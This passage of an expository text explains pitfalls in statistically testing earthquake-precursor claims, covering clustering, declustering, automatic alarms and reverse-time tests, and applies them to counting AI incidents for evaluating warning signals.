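| Simulated earthquakes | p-value, Liberia to Omsk | p-value, Réunion to Omsk |
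|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Real gaps in random order | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Real gaps, each linked to the last | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The observed difference in rates is the same in all three rows. The p-values rise because clustered earthquakes produce more extreme results by chance. Somewhere in the search, a burst will land inside the windows or a quiet spell outside them.

The Réunion result shows how strong a chance association can look. The earthquake rate inside the best windows was about seven times the rate outside. But those windows lasted 116 hours, and a new anomaly began every 53 hours on average, so very little time was left outside them. One quiet spell in that remaining time could produce the whole difference. Michael also split the record in half and found that the best delay and duration differed between the halves, which one would not expect of a physical precursor.

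Even the third simulation clusters less than the real earthquakes did, so the true p-values are probably higher still. Michael (1997), in *Testing prediction methods*, concluded that a method succeeds only if it passes against a model that fully reproduces the observed clustering, but that a method can be rejected if it fails against a model with too little clustering. A company could therefore start with the easy Poisson test, which assumes no clustering, and drop any signal that fails. This rule works for scores that count events, as Michael's did, but not for scores that count successful alarms, because the Poisson assumption can make that test too strict.

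### How CSEP replaced the Poisson distribution

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international community of researchers, tests forecasts against future earthquakes. Its forecasts give an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a map. In the original *number test*, a forecast passes if the observed total lies within the central 95% of a Poisson distribution whose mean is the forecast total. Because earthquakes cluster, their totals vary more than this distribution allows, so the test can reject sound forecasts. In tests of alarms, the Poisson assumption has the opposite effect and can let worthless alarms pass.

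Researchers proposed the *negative binomial distribution* as a replacement for the Poisson distribution. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, derives it by assuming that events follow a Poisson process whose rate is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. If the mean is m, the variance is m + κm², where κ measures the extra spread. When κ = 0, the distribution is Poisson.

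Alternatives to the Poisson distribution took more than a decade to become routine in earthquake forecast testing. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) dropped the Poisson distribution for its total count, and *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers* (2009) traced the extra variance to the branching of earthquakes into aftershocks. In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010), several forecasts failed under the Poisson distribution but passed under the negative binomial. Only borderline cases changed, however, and the Poisson p-values were often roughly right. CSEP's software now offers both versions of the test, according to *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025).

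In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (2022), Bayona, Savran and colleagues took the mean from each forecast and the variance from past earthquake counts. They counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in successive ten-year periods from 1932 to 2010 and found a variance of about 314 for California. A forecast of 60 earthquakes would allow roughly 45 to 76 under a Poisson distribution, but roughly 30 to 99 with a variance of 314.

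California had only 40 such earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. Every forecast that Bayona and colleagues tested had predicted too many. All of them failed the Poisson test, and only a few passed the negative binomial test, which allows a wider range of counts. The width of that range is uncertain because it is estimated from the years 1932 to 2010, which contain fewer than eight full decades. A company with three years of incident records would have even less data for estimating it.

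#### Counting active cells

The same researchers introduced *binary* tests, which ask only whether a cell had any earthquakes. A burst in one cell then counts once.

In December 2016, three earthquakes struck a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. The leading California forecast had given that cell a probability of about 1 in 400 of having any earthquake in the decade. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly three is about the cube of that probability divided by six, or 1 in 400 million. The Poisson test penalised the forecast as though the three earthquakes were independent, although the second and third were hardly surprising after the first.

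Across the whole map, six cells had more than one earthquake, and they contributed 39% of the forecast's Poisson score for location but only 18% of its binary score. The forecast still failed the binary test because many of the 40 earthquakes struck where the forecast rate was low.

#### Newer results

The largest comparison so far uses forecasts that computers issued every midnight in California from 2007 to 2018. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes them. Bayona and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Only two models passed the Poisson number test, while 20 passed the negative binomial number test.

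That is a much bigger change than in Italy, probably because there were so many earthquakes. The Poisson range narrows as a share of the mean as the count grows, and at 600 events it is only about 8% either side. One ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes, 17% more than the 579 that occurred. The forecast fails the Poisson test badly, even though this is a good result for an 11-year forecast of clustered events.

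The drawback of the negative binomial test is that it is lenient. It also passed a model whose forecast total was about 44% too high. Agreement over 11 years can also hide failure on the days that matter most. Every model forecast too few earthquakes for the days on which four of the main sequences began, though over 80% of the models matched the daily counts throughout the two weeks after three of those days.

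A forecast that already includes triggering can still go wrong if it treats the count as Poisson. Alim forecast weekly earthquake counts for cells covering the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia. An ETAS model with Poisson counts forecast 0.72 cases in which a cell had three or more earthquakes in a week, but there were six (p = 0.00009). The model used data on earlier earthquakes but left out aftershocks of earthquakes within the forecast week. With one extra parameter for spread, it forecast 4.45 cases, which is consistent with six. On new data from 2024 to September 2026, the Poisson forecasts failed again, and all but one of the models with extra spread passed.

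The negative binomial may also be too narrow. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) found that real counts can be more extreme than it predicts, and proposed using the observed distribution of counts for short periods. A growing alternative is to simulate counts instead of assuming a named distribution. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) compared each day's count with 100,000 simulated versions of that day. The observed counts generally agreed with the simulations, but swarms, which are bursts without one dominant earthquake, were harder to forecast.

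### An alarm that only looks backwards

Wider distributions and better simulations deal with having too few independent events. They don't help when the alarms themselves depend on past events.

Suppose the company has 30 incidents in three years, again in ten groups of three, each spanning four days. It adopts an *automatic alarm*, a rule that raises a seven-day alarm after every incident and uses no other information. The alarms for one group merge into a stretch of 11 days, four from the first incident to the last and seven after that. Ten groups make 110 days, so coverage is 10%.

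Chance would produce three hits. The rule gets 20, because the second and third incidents in every group fall under the alarm that the first one started. The gain is 6.7 and the binomial p-value is about one in ten trillion. But the rule predicted none of the ten first incidents, and anyone who read the incident log could have predicted the other 20.

Correcting for the groups doesn't reveal the problem, and neither does testing the same alarms against simulated clustered incidents. All ten groups contain a hit, which at 10% coverage appears to have a one-in-ten-billion probability of happening by chance. In the simulations, about one group in ten would fall within those alarms on average, so 20 hits would still have a p-value well below 0.001. Binary counting also leaves the number of hits unchanged if the three incidents in a group fall on different days and each day is a separate cell.

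A company could create such an alarm by accident. If its staff make the filter more sensitive for a week after each incident, the count of flagged conversations rises and passes the limit. The signal then reflects the timing of past incidents, although it appears to measure user behaviour.

### Luen and Stark's experiment

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, showed that this happens with real earthquakes and a commonly used test. They applied two automatic rules to a worldwide catalogue, using minimum magnitudes of 5.5 and 5.8.

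Under the simple rule, every earthquake at or above the minimum magnitude starts an alarm for another such earthquake within 50 kilometres over the next 21 days. Most hits under this rule could be ordinary aftershocks. The strict rule therefore counts an earthquake as a hit only if it is at least as large as every other earthquake within 50 kilometres in the preceding 21 days. This excludes aftershocks smaller than a mainshock within those limits. An aftershock that follows a smaller one can still count as a hit if no larger earthquake occurred within the same distance and period.

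For the test, Luen and Stark kept the alarms and each earthquake's place and magnitude fixed, but shuffled the times among the earthquakes. They did this 1,000 times and counted the hits under the strict rule in each shuffled catalogue.

| Years | Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes, each starting an alarm | Hits, simple rule | Hits, strict rule | Most hits in any shuffle, strict rule | p-value, strict rule |
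|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 | below 0.001 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 | below 0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 | below 0.001 |

The strict rule passed at the 0.05 threshold in all four cases, and in three of them no shuffled catalogue did as well as the real one. The alarms covered less than 0.04% of the world's surface and time. But the rule caught only between 3% and 7% of the earthquakes, and Luen and Stark do not claim it is a good rule.

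The p-values are low because the shuffle destroys the pattern that the rule relies on. In the real catalogue, an earthquake in one place is often followed within days by another nearby. After shuffling, the two earthquakes keep their places but may be years apart. The rule still gets some hits by luck, because certain places have many earthquakes. In the first row, we would expect less than one hit from the alarms' coverage if earthquakes struck evenly over the globe, but one shuffle had 28. The shuffle therefore preserves clustering in space but removes the tendency of neighbouring earthquakes to come close together in time.

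The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis that every assignment of times to earthquakes is equally likely, but that hypothesis was already known to be false. Rejecting it shows only that earthquakes cluster, so an analyst can't conclude from it that the alarms have merit.

### Why the alarms cannot stay fixed

Luen and Stark's second objection is that the test shuffles the incidents but keeps the alarms fixed, even though the rule raises alarms in response to incidents. Suppose one of the company's incidents happened on 3 March and started an alarm that lasted until 10 March. If a shuffle moves the incident to July, the alarm stays in March, but the rule would have raised it in July had the incident happened then. The test therefore compares the rule with a fixed set of alarms that doesn't depend on when the shuffled incidents occur.

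Many of the tests of VAN keep the alarms fixed. Luen and Stark's examples include work by Mulargia and Gasperini, by Riedel and by the VAN group itself, so the practice didn't favour either side's conclusion in advance. Kagan's simulation also kept the alarms fixed and gave each Greek earthquake a new random time.

The test needs to simulate events that cluster and apply the alarm rule anew to each simulated record. Raising new alarms in every shuffled catalogue would not be enough, because shuffling removes the bursts and the rule would still do better on the real earthquakes. If the company simulated groups of three incidents and applied its seven-day rule to each simulated record, the rule would catch about 20 of 30 incidents every time, so the real score would correctly look ordinary.

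This works only when the tester can write down the rule that produces the alarms. Nobody can calculate which electric signals the VAN group would have reported if the earthquakes had come at other times, or how many conversations a filter would have flagged if the incidents had come at other times. Keeping the alarms fixed is defensible when there is good reason to think the signal does not respond to earlier events. Michael kept the radio anomalies fixed and randomised only the earthquakes, because gaps in the recording made the anomalies impossible to model. That assumption is hard to defend for flagged conversations, because users and staff can both change what gets flagged after an incident.

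Luen and Stark prefer to leave the events as they happened and change the forecast that the signal is tested against. They argue that a meteorologist who cannot beat the rule "if it rains today, predict rain tomorrow" has little to offer, and that the equivalent for earthquakes is the automatic alarm, which predicts another earthquake after each one. Under this approach, a signal would have to beat a *history-only forecast*, one made from past events alone. The older remedy is *declustering*, which removes dependent events from the record before testing, but Luen and Stark doubt that the remaining events follow a Poisson process. The usual method deletes every smaller event within a set time and distance of a larger one, which can leave the remaining events more evenly spaced than chance would make them.

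## Aftershocks and postcursors: which events should count

Declustering removes events from the record on the grounds that a forecaster should not be judged on them. Whether that is fair depends on what the forecaster set out to predict. Riedel calls an event a *postcursor* if it follows an earlier one, as an aftershock does, and the forecaster did not try to predict it. Leaving postcursors in the record can make a forecaster look worse than chance.

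### Why a p-value can come close to 1

Many of Mulargia and Gasperini's tests of VAN gave p-values of about 0.999. Riedel considered three explanations for such poor results: VAN was extremely unlucky, earthquakes tended not to occur during its alarms, or the test wrongly assumed that earthquakes are independent and evenly spread over time. Riedel favoured the last explanation, because many of the earthquakes were probably aftershocks that VAN had not tried to predict.

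Suppose a signal is worthless, and a tester calculates that its alarms should catch 100 events by chance. One event in ten is a postcursor, and the forecaster raises no alarms for those, so the alarms catch about 90 events. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, the probability of catching 90 or more (the p-value) is about 0.85, which is unremarkable. With ten times as much data, the alarms catch 900 events against an expected 1,000, and the p-value rises to 0.999.

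The shortfall is 10% both times, but the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so it grows only from 10 to 32. Ten missing hits are one standard deviation, while 100 are more than three. Collecting more data therefore makes the misleading result look more certain.

The same error can hide real skill. A forecaster with a true gain of 1.1 on the events it targets would score 990 hits in the larger record. The p-value is 0.63 when those hits are tested against 1,000 expected hits, but 0.002 when they are tested against the correct figure of 900.

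Mulargia and Gasperini's formula also counted every earthquake inside every alarm, but correcting the formula would not remove the postcursors from the record. Varotsos and colleagues had complained about the aftershocks too. Riedel agreed that someone should repeat the test without aftershocks, but thought it unfortunate that the VAN group had given no criterion for excluding them.

Without a stated rule, a forecaster can dismiss a miss as an aftershock but count a hit that is also an aftershock. The company in the first example had five hits among ten incidents at 20% coverage, with p = 0.033. If it decides afterwards that two of its misses were repeats, it has five hits among eight incidents, with p = 0.010. Jackson therefore asked for a quantitative description of the earthquakes a method predicts, with complete lists of those it predicted and those it missed. Jackson found that VAN was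 not yet a testable hypothesis by that standard.

A tester must also decide whether to count small earthquakes as hits. In *Reply II to "VAN"* (1996), Varotsos, Eftaxias and Lazaridou calculated from Mulargia and Gasperini's tables that 79% of VAN's predictions had succeeded. The figure is 45% if only earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more count. VAN issued predictions only for magnitude 5.0 and above, but its tolerance of 0.7 meant that a magnitude 4.3 earthquake could fulfil one. A tester can reasonably count those smaller earthquakes as hits if the number of hits expected by chance includes them too.

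### Kagan's retest

Kagan tested how VAN's score changes when aftershocks are removed, using the VAN group's updated rules and its list of predictions from 1987 to 1989. An alarm lasted 11 days after a single electric signal and 22 days after a series of them. An earthquake counted as a hit if its magnitude was at least 5.0 and within 0.7 of the predicted magnitude, and if it struck within 100 kilometres of the predicted place. Twenty-eight predictions were specific enough to test and were for large enough earthquakes. Five of them succeeded, and two of those five matched two earthquakes each, which made seven hits.

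| Test | Hits | Expected hits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, Greek catalogue, all earthquakes | 7 | 3.26 | 0.036 |
| VAN, Greek catalogue, declustered with short windows | 6 | 2.5 | 0.033 |
| VAN, Greek catalogue, declustered with long windows | 3 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| VAN, American catalogue, all earthquakes | 6 | not stated | 0.116 |
| Automatic alarm, Greek catalogue | 7 | 2.20 | 0.004 |

VAN passes at the 0.05 threshold on the full Greek catalogue. Kagan pointed out that the VAN group had adjusted its rules after seeing these data, which in principle should disqualify any result, but he continued the analysis as a model for future tests.

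To decluster the catalogue, Kagan drew a window in distance and time around each earthquake and deleted any other earthquake that fell inside it. For an earthquake of magnitude M the limits were

R = 2.5 × 10^((1.2M − 4)/3) kilometres  and  T = (10/3) × 10^(2(M − 4 − c)/3) days

where c is a setting that the analyst chooses. At magnitude 5, the window reaches 12 kilometres. It lasts 3.3 days if c = 1 and about 15 days if c = 0.

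The short windows removed only one earthquake. The long windows removed four of the 46 in the catalogue, and all four were VAN hits. Three followed a magnitude 5.8 earthquake of 18 May 1988 within 19 days and 13 kilometres, so calling them aftershocks is reasonable. The fourth, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on 16 October, was the largest of VAN's seven hits. The long windows removed it because a magnitude 5.5 earthquake had struck nearby 24 days earlier. Restoring it would give VAN four hits and a p-value of roughly 0.17, which would still fail the test, but by a smaller margin.

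Kagan also thinned the predictions, keeping only those issued more than 11 days after the previous one, which removed nine of the 28. Thinning only the earthquakes would have biased the test against VAN, because an alarm raised during an aftershock sequence has little chance of success once the aftershocks are deleted, but it still adds to coverage and so to the expected hits. Thinning the predictions removed none of VAN's hits, since the totals of six and three follow from the deleted earthquakes alone. Kagan admitted that it is hard to devise an unambiguous rule for thinning predictions.

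The American (USGS) catalogue gave p = 0.116 even with aftershocks included. Kagan repeated the simulation with earthquakes from 1965 to 1993, in case three years were too short a sample, and got p = 0.099. So whether VAN passes depends on the choice of catalogue as well as on the treatment of aftershocks.

The last row of the table shows the results of an automatic alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes. Kagan used the long time windows and made them reach 2.5 times as far. These alarms got as many hits as VAN, with fewer expected by chance. The p-value of 0.004 is too favourable because Kagan chose the settings after some experimentation, but there were only two to adjust, compared with six for VAN.

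The VAN group rejected these results. *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions-An attempt at statistical evaluation," by Y.Y. Kagan* (Varotsos and Lazaridou, 1996) said that Kagan had left out several successful predictions of mainshocks and had chosen an arbitrary minimum magnitude. It reported that VAN remained significant after declustering when those predictions were restored and the rules the group had suggested since 1986 were used. *Reply to "Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method"* (Varotsos and Lazaridou, 1996) quoted the outside study that compared VAN with random draws from past earthquakes. That study still found VAN "formally significant" after declustering both the catalogue and the predictions.

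The group also objected that Kagan's automatic alarm predicts almost only aftershocks, while most of VAN's successes were mainshocks. The two methods are not equally useful even with the same number of hits, because an automatic alarm can never predict the first earthquake of a sequence. The comparison still undermines the original test, in which a rule that uses no precursor got a better p-value than VAN.

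### The case against declustering

Kagan's two p-values of 0.033 and 0.35 came from the same earthquakes and method, with one setting changed. Kagan recommended agreeing on the method in advance, since no standard one existed. Omkar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison and reliability of declustering methods evaluated using an ETAS framework*, report that there is still no consensus on the most reliable method, and that different methods often leave substantially different records.

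Declustering methods can produce very different mainshock counts. Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2020), in *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks*, applied several common methods to Californian earthquakes since 1980. The most lenient method left 6.1 times as many mainshocks as the strictest. The most lenient method also left some clusters visible, so the record still did not meet the assumption declustering is meant to satisfy.

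More data will not necessarily settle which method is right. According to Zaliapin and Ben-Zion (2021), in *Perspectives on Clustering and Declustering of Earthquakes*, the problem has no unique correct solution. Most methods agree on the obvious cases, such as a dense burst just after a large earthquake, but disagree about the borderline ones, which make up a substantial part of the catalogue. This affects testing because a forecast of mainshocks can only be compared with a list of mainshocks, and that list depends on the method used.

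Declustering can also overcorrect, as Luen and Stark warned. Suppose the company's incidents are independent and occur every 20 days on average, and the company deletes any incident that comes within ten days after one it has kept. Each kept incident is then followed by ten empty days and an average wait of 20 more days, so kept incidents are 30 days apart on average. The rule has deleted a third of the record even though no incident depended on another. The standard deviation of the gaps is still 20 days, so over a long period the variance of the count is (20/30)² = 0.44 times that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

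In the declustered record, no alarm can succeed during the ten days after a kept incident, so the seven-day automatic alarm that caught 20 of 30 incidents in the earlier example would catch none. Declustering would remove the unfair advantage of a signal that rises after incidents, but it would also make that signal do worse than chance, even if it also gave some real warning.

Analysts must also choose which event to keep from each cluster. Zaliapin and Ben-Zion describe the two usual options, keeping the first event or keeping the largest. Keeping the first can remove the largest earthquake from the record, as happened with the earthquake of 16 October 1988. Keeping the largest makes severe events look more common than they are. Mizrahi and colleagues confirmed this with simulated catalogues in which mainshocks and aftershocks had the same size distribution. Declustering still raised the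 proportion of large earthquakes, so the method itself must have caused at least part of the increase.

### Counting only the first event

Keeping the first event of a sequence has a clear advantage in a test of warnings, because a rule that uses only past events can identify the first event but not the largest. An automatic alarm also cannot predict the first event, so a signal that does must contain some information beyond the timing of earlier events in the same cluster.

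Counting only the first event in a cluster can leave out the events that do most of the harm. The L'Aquila mainshock, for example, came late in a series of smaller earthquakes. If a tester treated that series as one cluster and counted only its first event, a signal that rose the day before the mainshock would earn no credit. According to studies that Mizrahi and colleagues cite, leaving out aftershocks can also seriously understate earthquake hazard, because aftershocks cause considerable damage.

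In the company's record of ten groups of three incidents, first-event scoring ignores 20 of the 30 incidents. It would give no credit to a signal that predicted, after a first incident, whether others were about to follow. Such a signal could be very useful, since the company might still have time to act. With first-event scoring, a signal with 20% coverage must also hit at least five of the ten remaining events to pass at the 0.05 threshold.

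Luen and Stark's strict rule is a compromise that counts an event unless a larger one came shortly before it nearby. It would count the L'Aquila mainshock and exclude most of its aftershocks. For AI incidents, this would mean counting a repeat only if it was at least as severe as everything before it in the group. But AI incidents have no agreed equivalent of magnitude, so someone would have to rate their severity without knowing when the alarms were. Luen and Stark's experiment also showed that automatic alarms can still pass a test that uses this rule.

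Scoring first and later events separately is better than deleting either kind. The score on first events shows whether the signal warns of new trouble. Later events matter too, but on those the signal should have to beat a forecast based only on past events.

### Variants, copycats and repeated reports

With AI incidents, unlike earthquakes, investigators can sometimes find out why two events resemble each other, for example by reading the conversations involved. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that editors compile mainly from news reports, already groups incidents by cause. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a *variant* as an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. If a face-recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people, the first known case is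 the incident and each further case is a variant of it.

The definition of a variant was meant to save editors' time, since nobody could investigate every repeat by hand. McGregor and colleagues expected the number of incidents to climb almost vertically once companies deployed generative models. The definition was not designed for testing warnings and has no time limit, so two incidents can be variants even if they are two years apart. A tester could borrow Kagan's method and group any incidents on the same system that occur within, say, seven days of each other. The two rules give different results for three common kinds of repetition.

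#### Many reports of one harm

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or almost five per incident. In one incident, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline was about 54 workers needing treatment and another was about 24 going to hospital, so a tester could easily mistake them for two incidents.

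These are duplicates rather than postcursors, and a test should always merge them. Otherwise an alarm raised after the first news story will get credit for predicting the rest of the coverage. A seven-day window would merge most of the news stories but would treat a lawsuit six months later as a new incident. The AIID's rule is better because a later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event normally becomes another report on the existing incident (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

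#### Repeat failures of one model version

Suppose an update weakens the assistant's safeguards on 1 March, similar incidents follow on 3, 9 and 15 March, and the company fixes the fault on 20 March. The variant rule puts all three incidents in one group, which seems right because they have a single cause. A seven-day window does the same if each incident restarts it, but if the window runs only from the first incident, the one on 15 March counts as new.

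The variant rule excludes too many incidents over longer periods. If the same fault returns in September after another update, the September incidents count as variants of those in March, even though a warning in late August would have been valuable. A fault can also cause failures at a steady rate for years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small probability of error can affect thousands of people when a language model has millions of users. Those failures share a cause but need not cluster in time, since each may be independent of the last. Counting only the first would reduce years of usable data to a single event.

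A workable rule would start a new group after a fix, or after a quiet period whose length is set beforehand. It should also treat each model version as a separate system. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so the same label in 2022 and 2026 may refer to different technology. However, incident reports may not contain enough detail to apply this rule. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of self-driving car accidents often omit the technical details that would distinguish one failure from another.

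#### Copycat misuse

Copycat incidents are the closest equivalent to aftershocks because one incident triggers the next. Suppose a user publishes a prompt that gets an assistant to write convincing scam messages, and within a week others are using it on four competing assistants. The variant rule does not link these incidents because they involve different systems. Atherton and McGregor would record them as "related incidents" instead. A seven-day window for each system would also count the first case on each assistant as new. Under either rule, an alarm that covered all the assistants after the first news report could score four hits by predicting imitation.

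It makes more sense to group copycat incidents by the method used, across all systems. This requires evidence that later users got the method from earlier ones, because two people can invent the same trick independently.

Organised campaigns are harder to count. The AIID may hold one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, and a test that uses both would count the deepfake twice. Paeth and colleagues add that some campaigns have no clear beginning or end. Without a clear beginning, we can't tell whether an alarm came before the campaign.

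#### The effect on the result

Suppose the company's ten incidents generated 20 news reports, and ten of those reports were about the five hits. Six of the incidents were the first in their group, and two of those six were hits. With coverage of 20%, counting reports gives ten hits out of 20 and p = 0.003. Counting incidents gives five out of ten and p = 0.033, as before. Counting only first incidents gives two out of six and p = 0.34.

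The company should therefore choose its main rule before it looks at the alarms, and merge alarms that belong to a single burst, as Kagan did. It should then publish the results under several reasonable rules. Zaliapin and Ben-Zion likewise recommend examining a range of declustered earthquake records, which they think may be more informative than choosing one as correct.

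## Telling a signal that comes before from one that comes after

Four earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more struck one small area of western Greece in 1988. Kagan dates them to 18 May, 22 May, 2 June and 6 June. *Statistical Significance of Earth’s Electric and Magnetic Field Variations Preceding Earthquakes* reports that the VAN group recorded electric signals on 15, 21 and 30 May and on 4 and 10 June. An earthquake followed each of the first four signals within three days, but each of the last four signals also came two to eight days after an earthquake. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the signals warned of the earthquakes or resulted from them.

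The same difficulty arises in any burst of events. Because the events are close together, whatever happens soon after one usually happens soon before the next. A signal that only reacts to incidents will therefore appear to predict every incident in a burst except the first, as an automatic alarm does.

### Turning the alarms around

A *reverse-time test* checks whether alarms match earlier events as well as they match later ones. The tester counts the hits again with each alarm reversed, so that a seven-day alarm covers the seven days before the signal instead of the seven days after it. Because the alarm's length stays the same, a signal unrelated to the events would get about the same number of hits in each direction.

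The company's three-year record has 30 incidents in ten groups. The table compares three possible signals, assuming that the incidents in each group fall on days 0, 2 and 4.

| Signal | Days of the signal in each group | Forward hits | Reverse hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts one day after every incident | 1, 3, 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Warns one day before every incident | −1, 1, 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Warns one day before the first incident only | −1 | 30 | 0 |

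Chance would produce about three hits in either direction for the first two signals and two for the third. The tester has to compare the two directions, because with only the forward test they would accept the reacting signal, which scores 20, and with only the reverse test they would reject the perfect warning, which also scores 20.

The reacting signal and the perfect warning both occur on days 1 and 3. They differ only at the edges of the group, where the reacting signal occurs on day 5 and the perfect warning on day −1. The company could therefore check each group once for a signal shortly before its first incident or shortly after its last. If a group with only one of the two were equally likely to have either, the probability that the signal came before the first incident in ten out of ten such groups would be about 1 in 1,000.

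### VAN predictions that followed earthquakes

Mulargia and Gasperini ran their test of VAN a second time with the 11-day and 22-day windows placed before each prediction instead of after it. They combined two window lengths, two distances, five magnitude ranges, two ways of applying the magnitude tolerance and two versions of the test region, which makes 80 comparisons in each direction. The lowest p-value with the windows after the predictions was 0.17. Two p-values with the windows before the predictions were below 0.05, both for earthquakes or predictions of magnitude 5.8 or more.

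| Comparison | Forward matches | Forward p-value | Backward matches | Backward p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 predictions of magnitude 5.8 or more, 30 km, 11 days | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 4 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, 120 km, 11 days | 2 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.040 |
| All 29 predictions, 30 km, 11 days | 1 | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 |
| All 29 predictions, 120 km, 22 days | 28 | 1.00 | 26 | 1.00 |

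Mulargia and Gasperini concluded that VAN predictions had followed large earthquakes too often for chance to explain. Their p-values do not support that much confidence. In 80 sound comparisons, chance would produce an average of four p-values below 0.05, and they found two. The average for their tests would be lower than four, because the formula overstated the expected hits and so most of the comparisons could not have produced a low p-value. But the comparisons reuse the same predictions and earthquakes, so low p-values tend to occur together.

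The two results also depend on very few matches. With one match instead of two, the p-value of 0.028 would have been 0.23. In the second row of the table, one extra match separates the best forward result, which Mulargia and Gasperini attributed to chance, from a backward result they considered significant.

The raw counts are more persuasive. The choice of region doesn't affect the number of matches, so there are 40 distinct combinations of rules. In 31 of them, more predictions matched earlier earthquakes than later ones. Five had more matches with later earthquakes, and four were ties. The largest contrast, in the third row, is nine matches with earlier earthquakes and one with a later earthquake. If each matched prediction were equally likely to go either way, the probability of nine or more of the ten matching earlier earthquakes would be about 1%. The p-values of 1.00 don't show this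 contrast because the formula compares the nine matches with hundreds of small earthquakes.

That 1% is too favourable to the claim, because it comes from the most extreme of 40 combinations and treats the nine predictions as independent, even though VAN's signals came in bursts, as in the spring of 1988. New data provide a better test. In their 1996 re-analysis, Mulargia and Gasperini counted 13 earthquakes that were followed within 11 days by a nearby prediction, and they reported the same tendency in the separate predictions from 1990 to 1992.

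Varotsos and colleagues rejected the backward result, arguing that it came from including aftershocks in a Poisson calculation. For earthquakes of magnitude 5.3 or more, they counted six forward and six backward matches when they included dependent earthquakes, but five forward and two backward when they included only independent ones. They also pointed out that the procedure would find a backward association even for an ideal method that predicted every mainshock and aftershock.

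The second argument is correct, as the perfect warning with 20 reverse hits shows. But that warning scores more hits forward than backward, so the argument can't explain a record with more backward matches than forward ones. The VAN group's own counts don't establish the direction either, because if each of seven matches were equally likely to be forward or backward, five or more would be forward 23% of the time. The result also depends on which earthquakes one accepts as independent, as it did in Kagan's retest.

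Even if signals really do tend to follow earthquakes, there is more than one possible explanation. Kagan noted that the VAN group had no formal procedure for processing its signals, so its members may have interpreted them differently in active periods than in quiet ones. Kagan also left open the possibility that real signals occur both before strong earthquakes and during aftershock sequences. Jackson thought a plausible precursor should vary during the earthquake as well as before it. A signal that responds to past events may therefore still be useful, but its forward hits inside a burst are poor evidence that it gives warning.

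### Radon and randomly placed alarms

After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 and the Emilia-Romagna earthquakes of 2012, Italy's civil protection department funded nine research groups to investigate precursors. Three produced testable predictions by the May 2013 deadline. Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues evaluated all three in *Purported precursors* (2015) and ran a reverse-time test on one based on the radon level in a well at Cazzaso in north-eastern Italy.

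Instead of simulating earthquakes, they kept the real ones and simulated alarms. Each random set had the same number of alarms as the real record, with the same lengths and no overlaps. Suppose there are A alarms with a combined length of L days in a record of T days. The procedure is then:

1. Put the alarm lengths in random order.
2. Draw A random times between 0 and T − L, and sort them.
3. Start each alarm at its random time plus the combined length of all the alarms before it.

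This amounts to cutting the alarms out of the record, closing the gaps, choosing random points in what remains and inserting an alarm at each point. If the company has alarms of 10, 15 and 15 days in a 200-day record, removing them leaves 160 days, so the random times must lie between 0 and 160. Suppose they are 30, 70 and 120, and the alarms happen to be in the order given. The first alarm then starts on day 30, the second on day 80 and the third on day 145. The published version draws A + 1 random times but places only A alarms. If the latest time is the one left unused, the alarms fall slightly too early on average, so drawing exactly A times is safer.

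This method needs no model of earthquakes, which is its great advantage. The real events keep all their clustering, so a wrong model cannot produce a false success.

The radon data included 17,783 measurements between November 2002 and March 2013, with gaps covering about 41% of the period. The researcher who proposed the signal had used one threshold for an anomaly up to 2009 and a much lower one from 2010, without explaining why. Mulargia and colleagues suspected that the change was meant to make the signal look more accurate in hindsight. They replaced both thresholds with a single one, two standard deviations above the mean, which 807 measurements reached.

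Nobody had specified how long an alarm should last or how far from the well it should extend, so Mulargia and colleagues tried four durations and four distances, for 16 windows in all. They merged overlapping alarms and counted earthquakes of magnitude 3.0 or more. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the forward success rate, then the reverse rate. These must be shares of earthquakes, because some of them fall as the distance grows, and the share of successful alarms could not.

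| Alarm length | Coverage | Within 15 km | Within 30 km | Within 50 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 17% | 40% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 13% / 13% | 8% / 10% |
| 15 days | 27% | 40% / 20% | 36% / 27% | 42% / 23% | 30% / 16% |
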